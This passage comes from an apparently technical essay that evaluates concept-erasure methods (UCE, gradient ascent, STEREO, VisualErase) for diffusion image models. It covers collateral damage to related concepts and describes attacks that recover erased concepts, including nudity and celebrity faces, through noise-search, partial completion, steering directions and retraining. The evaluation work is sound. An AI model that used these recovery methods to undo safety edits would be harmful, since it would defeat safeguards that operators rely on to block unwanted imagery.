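Lu and colleagues also computed how well the filled area alone matched the concept. The scores were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. That order makes more sense, but each score has a spread of two to three points, so the test separates the methods much less clearly than partial completion does.

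### What destruction costs

After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts is 52.2%, compared with 75.0% after UCE. The unedited model would probably score about 78%, since each concept counts as unrelated when another is the target. So gradient ascent reduces accuracy on unrelated concepts by about a third.

Most of the loss is specific to the erased object or things like it. If general damage were the only cause, we would expect partial completion to fall by about a third as well, to 52%, but it fell to 3.2%.

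Testing on concepts as unrelated as parachutes and churches may also understate the damage. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect on 25 others. The damage fell mainly on close relatives, so erasing the English springer mostly harmed other dogs. The two exceptions were bell cotes and oboes, which the model had drawn poorly from the start and drew worse whichever concept was erased. Redirecting the erased concept to a close relative, such as another spaniel, did less damage than redirecting it to an empty prompt.

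*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model gets worse at drawing people in general as developers erase more celebrities from it.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can avoid such damage entirely. They treat a concept as a region in the space of the network's internal values and call the fraction of that region shared with other concepts κ. Under their assumptions,

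γ ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

where γ is the average shift in the internal values for other concepts, ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased one, and L limits how fast that probability can change as the internal values move. They estimate κ at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. For equally thorough erasure and the same L, the minimum shift is then 3.3 times larger for dogs. The shift they measured in related concepts under STEREO was 3.4 times larger.

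The theorem concerns shifts in internal values, which need not make a picture worse. Its proof assumes that at least a fraction κ of the prompts for all other concepts falls in the shared region, which seems a strong assumption because most concepts are nothing like a dog. The experiments are more convincing. Across five concepts, none of the thirteen methods both removed the target from more than 90% of pictures and kept more than 80% of the model's accuracy on related concepts. UCE scored 80.6% and 88.6% on these two measures, and STEREO scored 99.8% and 18.0%.

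### Editing the estimate without the prompt

If guidance and the learned image distribution are separate factors, training only the estimate made with the prompt should leave much of the concept in place. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this directly.

One method uses pictures in the style of Van Gogh paired with realistic versions of the same scenes. Let x be the latent of a Van Gogh-style picture and x′ the latent of its realistic version. Adding noise ε to x gives z = αx + σε, where α and σ set the amounts of latent and noise. The correct noise estimate is ε, but the method trains the network to estimate (z − αx′)/σ instead, so that removing the estimated noise from z leaves the realistic version. This training can apply to the network's estimate with the prompt, its estimate without the prompt, or both.

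To see what remained of the concept, they used a test from *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The test searches for starting noise that makes the edited model reproduce a picture of the erased concept from an empty prompt. The table also gives the FID, which measures how much a model's pictures differ statistically from real ones. A lower FID is better.

| Estimate trained | Style recovered without text | FID |
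|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 76% | 14.0 |
| With the prompt | 66% | 16.0 |
| Without the prompt | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with a term that preserves other pictures | 0% | 14.7 |

Training the estimate made with the prompt barely reduced recovery of the style, while training the one made without it nearly eliminated recovery. This fits the mapping well, although the two estimates share all their parameters and the comparison covers only one style. The location of the edit also mattered, since the test still recovered the style in 46% of cases when the full method was applied only to the cross-attention weights that process the prompt's words.

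In the last row, the method appears to destroy the concept with almost no damage to other images, but FID on general pictures could miss damage to closely related styles. The same group designed both the method and the test it passes, so an independent partial-completion test would be useful.

The text-free test's results for STEREO are consistent with those of Lu and colleagues. Six attacks that work through text recovered Van Gogh's style from STEREO at most 4% of the time and never recovered a celebrity's face. The text-free test recovered the style 46% of the time and the face 94% of the time.

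### How much the test itself supplies

In *TINA+*, Xiang and colleagues found that an unconstrained search for starting noise could make even a network with random parameters, which had learned nothing, reproduce the target picture. A successful search therefore doesn't by itself show that a model retains the concept. They added a penalty on paths that an ordinary diffusion process would not take, and checked the penalty on random networks.

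Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, ran into a similar problem with internal values. They compared the original model's values for matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, to derive a direction that represents the cat. They then added this direction to the edited model's values at every step. By their criterion, this recovered the concept in 40 of 67 combinations of method and concept. It succeeded in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

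These counts are exploratory because they take the better of two procedures on the same test scenes. For cats erased with UCE, the exploratory recovery rate was 76%. In a new test with the procedure fixed in advance, it was 7 out of 48 (15%), compared with none for random directions. The classifier also sometimes counted cat fur without a cat as a cat.

The added direction can produce a cat even when the prompt doesn't mention one, so the direction itself carries information about cats. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the edited model had retained. The same doubt applies to the unfinished pictures used in partial completion, but it is weaker when another edited model fails to produce the erased concept from the same picture.

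### A verdict on each method

For UCE, the evaluator should report that the edit lowered entry but left most of the continuation mechanism working. Even the reduction in entry is modest, since a rate of 4.4% is about one picture in 23, and on the five concepts that Wang and colleagues tested, 19.4% of the pictures from prompts naming the concept still showed it. UCE might be enough for a hosted service that wants fewer imitations of a painter and can tolerate some. For nudity, the operator would also need to filter the finished pictures, especially if users can upload pictures for the model to alter, since uploads offer a way around the edit. UCE is unsuitable for released weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that concepts erased by six methods, including UCE, often return after very little retraining.

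Gradient ascent changed the later factors. The model rarely produced the object even when given a partial image or a learned word for it, and the drop was much larger than general damage would explain. The evaluator can call the content greatly reduced, but not removed, until a retraining test finds no trace of it when compared with a control never trained on the concept. The developer should still reject this version because it lost a third of its accuracy on unrelated concepts. A gentler run might keep more of that accuracy, but the concept might also return, so the evaluator would have to repeat the partial-completion test.

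STEREO nearly eliminated entry through text and weakened the continuation mechanism without disabling it. It could suit a service that accepts only text prompts, if the concept has few relatives that users care about, but it would be a poor way to erase one breed of dog. It fails for released weights and for any service that accepts unfinished pictures, because 21.2% of objects returned after ten supplied steps. Its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.8%, so it damages them almost as much as gradient ascent does, while removing the target concept less thoroughly.
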